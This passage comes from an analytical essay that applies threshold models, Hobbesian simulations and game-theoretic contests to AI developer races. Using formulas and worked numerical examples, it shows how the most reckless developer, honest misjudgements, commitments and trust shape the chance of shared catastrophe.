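A group's behavior is also a poor guide to what its members wanted. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people were the same. Similarly, every AI developer could be racing even if only one of them wanted to.

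The average threshold can be just as misleading. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Solving his equation on either side of the jump shows how small a change causes it. At a standard deviation of 12, about 1.9 per cent of a large crowd would riot unprompted, and about 4 per cent end up rioting. At 12.3, about 2.1 per cent would riot unprompted, and practically everyone ends up rioting.

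Small groups are especially unpredictable. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose residents have an even spread of thresholds. About 37 per cent of these crowds have no instigator, and another 14 per cent have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

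The leading AI developers are a far smaller group than that. Suppose there are five and one of them is reckless, while each of the other four is equally likely to wait until one, two, three or four others are racing. Counting the 256 possible combinations of thresholds gives these chances:

| Developers that end up racing | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the reckless one | 32% |
| Two | 12% |
| Three | 7% |
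| All five | 49% |

The reckless developer usually either races alone or draws everyone else into racing. If at least one of the others would follow a single racer, the chance that all five race rises to 71 per cent.

A gap between the thresholds may not protect the group for ever. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individuals' behaviour in Granovetter's model makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds. In Granovetter's second crowd, one of the two people with threshold 2 might join on impulse. The other would then see two rioters and join too, and the riot would spread to everyone if nobody dropped out. An AI developer could close a similar gap by starting to race because it believed a false rumour that a second rival had done so.

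Restraint can spread in the same way. In *Game theory meets threshold analysis* (2008), Vanderschraaf compared two methods that political theorists had applied to much the same problem. Game theorists had concluded that war in anarchy is inevitable even though everyone prefers peace, while tipping-point theorists had concluded that a revolution can succeed even though joining one seems irrational for each person. His Variable Belief Threshold model combines the methods and can account for both conclusions. So responding to one another's example doesn't by itself favour war. Dominators tilt the 2006 model towards war because they attack whatever others do, and the model has no players who always hold back.

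### Is war inevitable?

Schaefer and Sohn object that a simulation shows only what tends to happen, while Hobbes wanted a proof, and that simulation results can vary a great deal with the starting population. Vanderschraaf answers that a proof requires assuming that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. Schaefer and Sohn accept that simulations are a valuable alternative where that assumption is too strong, though not as a reconstruction of Hobbes. But Vanderschraaf's claim is about realistic circumstances, and three features of his model may be unrealistic.

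One simplifying assumption is that any player may meet any other. In real life, people have neighbours and friends, and pay more attention to some people than to others. Granovetter simulated crowds in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did. When thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99, the most common result for most friendship patterns he tried was a single rioter instead of 100. Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 per cent has ten friends in the crowd, counts each of them twice and doesn't know the instigator. That person sees one rioter out of 110, which is less than 1 per cent, and stays out. In the crowd with a gap in its thresholds, friendships sometimes let the riot grow, but rarely beyond five or ten people.

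Separating people into groups doesn't guarantee safety, however. Granovetter suspected that a little movement between clusters of people could sometimes spread a riot more than a lot of movement would. If too many rioters leave a cluster, those who remain may lose their nerve, and the riot there could collapse. Hobbes's dominators would also seek out victims, since they enjoy conquest.

Vanderschraaf's players also learn about the population as a whole rather than about particular people. For example, a group might have six moderates and four dominators, with the payoffs from Moehler's assurance game, under which a moderate tolerates at most a one-in-three chance of attack. Everyone meets everyone else once in each round, and the moderates begin by holding back. In the first round, a moderate gets 4 from each of the five other moderates and −2 from each of the four dominators, for a total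 of 12.

If the moderates learn only the average, each now knows that 44 per cent of its partners (four of nine) attacked, so they all attack everyone from then on and get 0 in every later round. If they remember what each player did, they attack only the four dominators, stay at peace with one another and get 20 in every later round, even though 40 per cent of the group are dominators.

Biologists have studied this sort of learning in animals with the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource and each can fight or give way. In the model in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2013), animals fight a great deal when they first come together, then become less aggressive as they learn against which opponents the harm from fighting would outweigh the gain. The model in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated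 Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) can end in open fighting, sharing or stable dominance, depending on its assumptions. These animals back down because losing the resource is better than losing a fight. A Hobbesian moderate has the opposite payoffs, so it fights when it knows its opponent is aggressive.

Remembering individual players also has limits among moderates. A player can remember that another attacked it, but not why. If two moderates attack each other pre-emptively out of fear, each has good reason to expect another attack, and they may keep fighting even though both would prefer peace.

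Reputations can make distrust worse when people pass on their opinions of one another. *The Leviathan model* (2012) simulates vain agents who form opinions of one another and spread them. Their vanity tends to make these opinions negative. Some runs end in general distrust, with all agents thinking badly of everyone, including themselves, while others end with one agent absolutely dominant. So a group whose members all know one another can also fall into Hobbes's war, though here wounded pride causes much of the distrust that fear causes in Vanderschraaf's model.

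The third doubtful feature is that moderates cannot avoid or exclude an aggressor. They can only attack or hold back, whereas real people can also refuse to deal with someone or threaten to retaliate. In *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, Patrzyk and Takáč (2017) simulated aggressive agents who seek dominance and threaten one another. They found that a system of mutual threats can emerge and maintain social order. Their result is a counterexample to the idea that a population with dominators must end in war.

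Hobbes could reply that excluding an aggressor takes cooperation, which frightened moderates lack. A moderate who shuns a dominator alone still has to fear an attack, and one who joins an alliance has to trust the other members. This reply is strong where people are strangers and attacks can come without warning, but much weaker where moderates already know one another and can see an attack coming. Vanderschraaf made a good case that war is likely among strangers who mix freely and can't escape one another, but "most realistic circumstances" include many other situations.

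### When the players are a handful of AI developers

Each leading AI developer can track its rivals individually, whereas Vanderschraaf's players meet at random. The developers also have more reason to think about the example they set. In a large population, one person's restraint barely changes the average, so it makes little difference if a myopic player ignores its own influence. In a group of five developers, each accounts for a quarter of the rival behavior that any other observes. Holding back for a while might be worthwhile if it persuaded even one rival to do the same.

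But being able to identify individual rivals helps AI developers less than it helped the moderates in the group of six moderates and four dominators. Those moderates could attack one player and spare another. A developer that speeds up its work races against all its rivals at once, including those that would have preferred to go slowly, even if it knows exactly which one is reckless. It can single out a rival in some other ways, such as by refusing to cooperate with it.

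The developers are more like Granovetter's crowd than Hobbes's strangers, because each can see roughly who is racing and has to decide how many racers are too many. A developer may also give some rivals more weight than others, much as Granovetter's rioters gave extra weight to their friends. It might ignore a reckless company that was years behind but respond at once to one that was about to overtake it. A reckless developer would then alarm the others more the closer it was to the lead.

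Developers also have less evidence to learn from than players in a simulation, who can meet as often as the programmer likes. A developer sees only a few major decisions by each rival and may not find out whether the rival skipped safety work to save time. Its first impressions therefore matter a lot. If it already suspects that its rivals are reckless, one aggressive release may make it race, while a developer with firmer trust might treat the same release as an exception.

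A developer may see a rival's decisions clearly and still misunderstand the reasons for them. If a company speeds up out of fear of a reckless developer, others may conclude that both are reckless. A cautious developer may be unwilling to tolerate two reckless rivals even if it would have tolerated one.

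## How the most reckless developer sets the level of risk for all

In the models so far, moderates fight because they fear being caught off guard, and they can often tolerate a few dominators. But in a race that may end in a shared disaster, one reckless developer may be enough to make all the others reckless, even if they know exactly who it is and fear no surprises, because their own caution no longer makes anyone safer.

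Later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, teams compete to create the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. Whether disaster follows depends only on how careful the winning team was. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that every developer ends up with a working product, and that the least restrained product determines whether disaster strikes them all.

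If the most reckless developer sets the level of risk for all, safety is a weakest-link good, a term from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, much as a sea wall keeps out no more water than its lowest section does. People have good reason to do their part, since nobody else can make up for their neglect, and Hirshleifer found that they provide considerably more than in standard models of public goods. Polborn argues that competition undoes much of this advantage, because in his game whoever builds the lowest section of the wall is also the most likely to win a prize.

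### Why nobody stays below the top

Each of *N* developers chooses a risk level, such as how much its AI may do without human approval. If any developer's level exceeds an unknown threshold, disaster strikes everyone. The chance of disaster therefore rises with the highest level anyone chooses, and the other developers' levels don't affect it.

If there is no disaster, one developer wins the prize. A developer with risk level *xᵢ* wins with probability

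*xᵢᵃ*/(*x*₁*ᵃ* + *x*₂*ᵃ* + … + *x*ₙ*ᵃ*)

Here *a* is decisiveness (in an earlier formula the letter stood for a payoff). If *a* is close to 0, all developers have about the same chance of winning, whatever levels they choose. If *a* is very large, the developer with the highest level is almost certain to win.

A disaster is worth −1 to each developer, losing a safe race is worth 0, and winning is worth *v*, which can differ between developers. A developer with *v* = 0.1 would accept a rise of one percentage point in the chance of disaster in return for a rise of ten points in its chance of winning. Polborn gives Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, as an example of a low *v*. When Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", which amounts to *v* = 0. He later agreed to continue if the chance was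 below about three in a million.

Suppose there are two developers and *a* is 3. The bolder one picks a level with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the other picks a level half as high. The cautious developer then has a one-in-nine chance of winning. If it matches its rival's level, its chance of winning rises to one in two, and the chance of disaster stays at 10 per cent. With *v* at 0.1, the cautious developer's payoff improves from −0.09 to −0.055.

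The same reasoning applies at any level of risk and to any developer that values winning at all. Any developer taking less risk than the most reckless one gains by moving up to the same level. So in every equilibrium where no developer picks at random, all developers choose the same level of risk.

The cautious developer gives up its caution because that caution no longer protects anyone, not because it is afraid. In Hobbes's account, by contrast, moderate people attack out of fear, to protect themselves.

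### Who decides how high the top is

Once all the developers are at the same level, the only tempting move is to a higher one. The developer with the highest *v* is the most tempted, so if it would rather stay put, so would all the others. Its preferences alone therefore determine which levels can last.

To find the lowest of them, suppose that the chance of disaster rises in proportion to the risk level, and let *x* be that chance when everyone is level. The developer that values winning most considers going 1 per cent higher. Its chance of winning a safe race would rise by about *a*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, each worth *v*, though only if there is no disaster. The chance of disaster would rise by *x* percentage points, and a disaster would cost the developer 1 plus the *v*/*N* that it could otherwise expect to win. The gain and the loss balance when

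*x*(1 + *v*/*N*) = (1 − *x*) · *a* · *v* · (*N* − 1)/*N*²

Solving for *x* gives Polborn's formula for the chance of disaster:

*x* = 1/(1 + [*N*²/(*N* − 1)] · [(1 + *v*/*N*)/(*a* · *v*)])

With two developers, it gives these figures, where *v* is the higher of their two values:

| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster if *v* = 0.1 | Chance of disaster if *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
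| *a* = 3 | 6.7% | 23.1% |
| *a* = 30 | 41.7% | 75.0% |

A developer with *v* = 0.1 would never accept an even chance of the prize or death, because it values the prize only a tenth as much as avoiding death. But two such developers will run a 41.7 per cent risk if a small lead is decisive enough.

If two developers have *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, replacing one with a developer whose *v* is 0.5 raises the risk from 6.7 to 23.1 per cent. Making the other developer more careful does not lower the risk, which would still be 23.1 per cent if that developer's *v* fell to 0.001.

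Both developers do worse than if they had lost a safe race, which would have given them a payoff of 0. The cautious developer's payoff is about −0.19 and the reckless one's is about −0.04. The reckless developer cannot get 0 by dropping out, because its rival would still be running the same risk.

These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but every higher level of risk is also an equilibrium, including the maximum. If all the others have chosen the most dangerous product possible, a developer that holds back gives up the prize without saving anyone. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle naturally on the safest equilibrium, and he notes that it is the only one if they move in turn. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) offers some support, since the people in its experiments moved in turn and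 shirked least under the weakest-link rule. But an AI developer that has made its move can always move again, and one that expects the others to be reckless has no reason to wait, so the figures in the table are better read as a minimum than as a forecast.

These figures also depend on how quickly the danger grows. If it grew with the square of the risk level, the 6.7 per cent figure would fall to 3.4 per cent, because each further step would add more danger than the last. If the most dangerous product possible carried less risk than the formula gives, everyone would build that product.

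### If speed is expensive, or every developer adds its own danger

In the basic model, a developer needs no extra resources to loosen its restrictions. In practice, matching a leading AI company takes chips, electricity and staff as well as a willingness to take risks. Polborn finds that once these requirements are included, developers that value winning much less than others may not match the leader.

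Even a small cost can keep a developer from matching its rival. For the cautious developer with *v* = 0.1, facing a rival at the 23.1 per cent level, moving from half that level to the full level is worth about 0.03, or 3 per cent of what a disaster would cost. If the move costs more than that, the developer stays where it is. A developer with *v* = 0.5 would pay up to 0.15. Costly speed also weakens Polborn's result that enough decisiveness pushes everyone to the maximum. The danger still comes from the developer at the highest level, because that level decides whether there is a disaster.

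His other assumption, that matching adds no risk, matters more. It holds when the danger lies in the technology itself. A bomb either could or could not ignite the atmosphere, so a second one of the same size would have added no risk. Similarly, if AI above a certain level of ability always escapes control, one company's AI is enough to cause the disaster. But the assumption does not hold for accidents caused by a company's own mistakes.

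Suppose instead that each developer runs a separate 10 per cent risk of destroying everyone, so that two of them together run a risk of 19 per cent. For the cautious developer with *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, staying out is worth −0.10 and matching is worth about −0.15, so it stays out and the reckless developer races alone. The cautious developer would join in only if it valued winning at more than about a fifth of the cost of disaster. Moderates may likewise yield to a reckless rival when they fear disaster more than defeat.

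Real AI development probably involves both kinds of danger. Companies that train similar systems in similar ways may share a hidden flaw, and each can also make its own mistakes. The more the danger comes from a shared flaw, the better Polborn's result holds.

### Two developers or five

Polborn finds that a race among many developers is less dangerous than a race between two. At *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, his formula gives a 6.7 per cent chance of disaster with two developers and 4.5 per cent with five.

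This happens for two reasons. In a larger group, taking slightly more risk is less likely to decide who wins, so a developer gains less from it. And the harm a disaster does to each developer hardly shrinks as the group grows, because a developer that dies is no better off if others die too. With pollution, by contrast, each polluter in a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm it causes.

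The formula covers only small steps, though. In a group of five, a player can benefit from a large jump even when a small one wouldn't help. Allowing for such jumps raises the five-player figure to 4.7 per cent, which is still below the two-player figure.

The comparison also assumes that the extra developers are no more reckless than the first two. If one of the five has *v* = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 17.9 per cent (18.1 per cent with large jumps), nearly three times the risk with two cautious developers. A larger group is also more likely to include an unusually reckless developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the same point about an AI race in which some players always take the unsafe route, and one of them wins if any are present.

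How these two effects compare depends on how common outliers are. Suppose each developer independently has some chance of being the *v* = 0.5 type and otherwise has *v* = 0.1. Averaging over the possible groups gives:

| Chance that a developer is reckless | Average risk with two developers | Average risk with five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 12.6% | 13.7% |

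The size of the group makes surprisingly little difference here. Far more depends on whether it contains a reckless developer at all.

Other models find a much stronger effect of numbers, and in the opposite direction. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams, *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and *e* is enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is at least *en*, there is no risk. With both *μ* and *e* at 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

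The difference comes from when a developer suffers from its own recklessness. In this model, only the winner's safety matters, so a team that cuts corners is harmed by it only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. As *n* grows, the expected harm to the team from cutting corners falls, but a given cut improves its chance of winning by as much as before. In Polborn's game, a developer that takes more risk than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins.

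Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only the weak ones take risks. With enmity between teams (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability relative to safety (*μ*) at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. With *μ* at 6, it lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is seldom weak.

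In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a different conclusion from Polborn's earlier one. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety, so unlike in the 2025 model, it must give up some safety to gain speed. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and makes disaster more likely.

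Beyond a critical number of firms, they continue to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a disaster would strike a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The two developers with payoffs of −0.19 and −0.04 were in the same position. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer by leaving room for safety work as well as speed.

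*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that more laboratories mean more risk. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In its baseline scenario, three racing laboratories run a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 per cent with two laboratories and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan assumes that each laboratory adds less to the danger as more join, so each has less reason to slow down for safety. Each also has more rivals to take the prize from.

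If an extra laboratory instead adds as much danger as the first ones did, each may race less hard as the group grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The decisiveness of the contest affects risk at least as much as the number of laboratories does. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk with three laboratories from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly below the figure for two.

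The argument that a race between two developers is the most dangerous assumes that every developer faces the full danger and that matching the most reckless one adds nothing to it. If each developer's risk adds to the total, or if developers must divide their money between safety and speed, a race among many is worse. These latter assumptions seem closer to how companies work, but under either set, a merger that removed the most reckless developer would do more good than one between two cautious developers.

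### Honest mistakes

A developer that underestimates the danger can set the risk for everyone, even if it wants victory no more than its rivals do. Suppose two developers both have *v* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, but one believes that every risk level is half as dangerous as it really is. That developer will hold at a level it thinks carries a 6.7 per cent risk. The true risk is 13.3 per cent, and its better-informed rival matches that level anyway.

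Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that misjudging a project's value does damage even among people who share the same good intentions. Suppose several agents can each carry out a project, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. None knows the project's true value, so each estimates it with some random error. A harmful project will go ahead if just one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

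If each agent has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their example, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 29 per cent with two agents, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten. Each agent's estimates are right on average, but the highest one in the group determines whether anybody goes ahead.

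In one historical example, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits at the time, although many other people could have introduced them. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they devastated large areas of farmland.

The curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate of the item's worth and so has probably paid too much. Experienced bidders correct for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents make a similar correction by asking what the project is probably worth if everybody else has looked at it and decided against it. When true values also follow a bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and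 each of four only if it is above 1. For four agents and a project worth −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent. A project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

Agents who find such calculations too hard can instead share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But they may not know who all the others are, the evidence may itself be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

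The remaining remedy is for agents to follow a rule about who decides, whatever they privately believe. Almost any rule helps. With five agents and a project worth −1, somebody goes ahead 58 per cent of the time if each agent decides alone. Letting only the tallest agent decide cuts this to 16 per cent, the same as if there were only one agent, and a majority vote cuts it to 3 per cent. Where a vote is impossible, each agent can try to imagine how one would turn out. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

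Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the others with access to them would presumably have refused. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Neither reply settles whether acting alone has done more good than harm. The objection is weaker for the most dangerous kinds of AI, though, because people can usually learn from a leak or a heresy that turns out badly, but not from a disaster that kills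 everyone.

The example also fits AI development imperfectly because it assumes that developers make independent errors. AI researchers read the same papers and change jobs between the same few companies, so their errors may be shared. If all the developers made the same error, five would be no more likely than one to go ahead when they should not, but a vote among them would not help either.

The model also assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to AI laboratories that race because each thinks that its rivals are less careful and that it would be the only safe owner of the technology. This is a slightly different mistake, since such a laboratory may be misjudging itself. If each of five laboratories believes it is the safest, at least four are wrong, and sharing evidence about the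 technology would not correct them.

The remedies also need everyone's goodwill. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to spray whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think there is a case for excluding the fifth nation from the vote, but that would not stop it from spraying.

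When a project needs everybody's consent, the curse is reversed, and whoever judges the project most pessimistically decides whether it goes ahead. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead. A single developer could likewise block a pause in AI development that required every developer to take part. The developer with the lowest opinion of the pause would probably be the one that thought AI least dangerous, so the same developer could both start a race and block the agreement to end it.

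### What one cautious developer can do

UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the 2026 model. If one firm can convincingly commit itself to caution, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. This is compatible with the 2025 model, in which a cautious developer's *v* made no difference to the risk. A developer that only prefers caution still ends up matching its rival, while a binding commitment would prevent it from doing so.

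Polborn does not analyse commitments, but their effect can be calculated from his payoffs. For the earlier pair with *v* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.5, and *a* at 3, the risk without a commitment is 23.1 per cent. If the cautious developer first binds itself to a level with a 10 per cent risk, the reckless one does best by choosing 15.4 per cent. If it binds itself to 5 per cent, the reckless one chooses 9.8 per cent. With its rival well behind, the reckless developer is already likely to win, so taking more risk would gain it little and could still kill it.

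Both developers are better off. The cautious developer's payoff improves from −0.19 to −0.14 with the first commitment and to −0.09 with the second, although it will probably lose the race. The reckless developer gains far more, as its payoff rises from −0.04 to about +0.18 with the first commitment.

A promise alone would not have this effect. Once the reckless developer has settled on 15.4 per cent, the cautious one can move up to the same level without adding to the danger. A reckless developer that expects this will go higher from the start, and the two end up back at 23.1 per cent.

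The result also holds only in a race between two. Suppose there are five developers, one with *v* = 0.5 and four with *v* = 0.1. If one of the cautious four withdraws completely, the other three still match the reckless one. The risk rises slightly, from 18.1 to 20 per cent, because each step upward counts for more in a race of four than in a race of five. If a cautious developer withdraws from a race of three, the risk rises from 22.2 to 23.1 per cent. All the cautious developers would have to bind themselves together to bring the risk down.

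Gan finds a similar pattern in a model with quite different assumptions. When one of *N* laboratories slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps if it merely survives. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five, more than fifteen times.

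If one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level that would be best for the group, the others slow down too, but only part of the way to that level. A rule binding all three would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 6 per cent. One laboratory acting alone achieves much less. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

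Government could supply some of the missing commitment. According to UChicago Harris, a public AI project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that a company can call for regulation while racing without being selfless or insincere. It may want rules for the whole industry because it would fall behind if it were cautious and its rivals were not.

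## What happens when a rival may never stop

A developer that can't bind itself in advance might still slow down if it expected its rival to notice and follow. That can't happen in Polborn's contest, because each developer picks its level of risk only once. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that decide at every moment whether to continue. It then lets each firm suspect that the other will never stop.

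Both firms improve their technology at the same steady speed, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a shared disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have. It is as if the disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology that neither firm will now reach.

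### If each firm sees the other stop

Going a little further raises a firm's later profits by some percentage but carries some chance of losing them all. If its rival has stopped, the firm should go on only while the percentage gain is larger than the chance of loss.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at level *x* with a rival at level *y* gets a share

*e*^(γ*x*)/(*e*^(γ*x*) + *e*^(γ*y*))

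of a prize worth *e*^(0.3*x*). Here γ is decisiveness. If γ is 1 and the firms are level, a small step forward raises profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, is 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*) when the leader is at level *t*. It reaches 0.8 at about *t* = 3.5, and this is the ceiling. No equilibrium takes either firm past it.

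To see why, suppose both firms have reached 3.5. If one stops, the other sees this at once and has nothing to gain by going on, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows it can end the race by stopping, and at this point ending the race is better than continuing. The argument also works with more than two firms, because the last one left would stop, so the second-to-last would too, and so on.

With these figures, the leader also always gets to at least about 1.9. It would stop there if its rival never moved from the starting point, because it would already have most of the market and another step would gain it less. A closer rival gives it more reason to go on.

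Before the ceiling, a firm behaves like a dominator and would keep going even if its rival had just stopped. Past the ceiling, it becomes a moderate and wants to stop if its rival does. The firm changes type as the technology gets more dangerous, even though its values stay the same.

The two firms don't race endlessly here because each can see the other stop, but the race can still be very dangerous by the time it reaches the ceiling. The cumulative chance of disaster is 44 per cent by 1.9 and 78 per cent by 3.5. If the firms could commit to stopping together on the date that suited them best, they would stop at about 1.0, with a 22 per cent risk. Moving forward together leaves their shares unchanged, so only the growth of the prize would count in favour of continuing.

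Even this much holds only if stopping development ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A firm then has to compare its gain with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ* is the hazard, *λ*′ is how fast it is rising and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. A severe but steady danger no longer gives any firm a reason to stop, since stopping doesn't reduce it. In the example, this expression never exceeds 0.4, while the gain to firms that are level is always 0.8, so the ceiling disappears.

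### If the news arrives late

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the firm has heard nothing, its rival may still be racing, or may have stopped without the news getting through. When one firm stops first, its profits shrink as its rival pulls ahead, and the disaster can still happen until the rival stops too.

Fudenberg and Koh study this with a simpler profit formula, *e*^(α*x* − β*y*), so that α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. The hazard *λ* is constant and larger than α, which means that each firm would stop immediately if it knew that the other had. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Endless racing is an equilibrium if

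ω ≤ *r*α/(*λ* − α + β)

With the paper's figures of *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 1/15. At that limit, news takes 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, while disaster strikes after an average of one unit of racing. A firm will therefore stop first if its rival has a better than one-in-sixteen chance of finding out before the disaster. Such a small chance is enough because stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing for ever is worth only 1.18 times.

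Delay matters more if the technology is less dangerous and the firms are less patient. With *λ* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.3, the chance that the news arrives in time has to be above 42 per cent.

When news is slower than the limit, the firms may race to disaster, but stopping together is also an equilibrium. When news is faster than the limit, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may hold out for a while, but the time they waste shrinks roughly in line with the average delay.

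### A rival that cannot be persuaded

Fudenberg and Koh then add what they call a "crazy type", a firm that never stops, whatever happens. They took the idea from David Kreps and Robert Wilson's 1982 paper *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, in which an established company may be the kind that fights every newcomer, even at a loss. Each firm is now rational with probability *p*, independently of the other, and *p* represents its rival's trust in it.

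The exact results need a few conditions. The paper assumes that β is less than α, α is less than *λ*, *r* is more than α − β and ω is at least β. The figures above break the condition on *r*, but all the payoffs stay finite, so they still serve as an illustration. With ω at 0.5, which is an average delay of two units, a rational firm's options are worth:

| Plan | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
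|---|---|---|
| Race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first and hope the rival follows | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop at the same time as a rational rival | 10 | 0.74 |
| Keep racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

In the middle column, the 1.18 at the top applies if a rational rival also races until it hears of a stop, and the 5.45 at the bottom applies if the rival stops at the start.

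Stopping first is worthwhile if 3.24*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*) is at least 1.18, which requires trust, *p*, of at least 17.4 per cent. Stopping together requires less trust. It must do at least as well as waiting for proof, so 10*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*) must be at least 5.45*p* + 1.18(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is at least 8.7 per cent.

For other figures, let *R* be the value of racing for ever, *A* the value of stopping beside a rival that never does, *F* the value of stopping first beside a rational rival, *T* the value of stopping together and *W* the value of waiting for proof. Fudenberg and Koh express trust as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and their two boundaries are

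(*R* − *A*)/(*T* − *W*) and (*R* − *A*)/(*F* − *R*)

where

- *R* = 1/(*r* + *λ* − α + β)
- *A* = 1/(*r* + *λ* + β)
- *T* = 1/*r*
- *F* = *A* + ω(*T* − *A*)/(ω + *r* + *λ* + β)
- *W* = (*r* + ω)/[*r*(ω + *r* + *λ* − α)]

If stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, there are three zones:

| Trust | In the example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
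| Intermediate | 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| High | Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and an endless race between them is unlikely if trust is well above the boundary |

In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most (upper boundary ÷ odds of trust)². This limit is 24 per cent at 30 per cent trust and 4.4 per cent at 50 per cent trust. The ratio is squared because an endless race requires both firms to hold out, and neither will do so if it thinks the other is too likely to.

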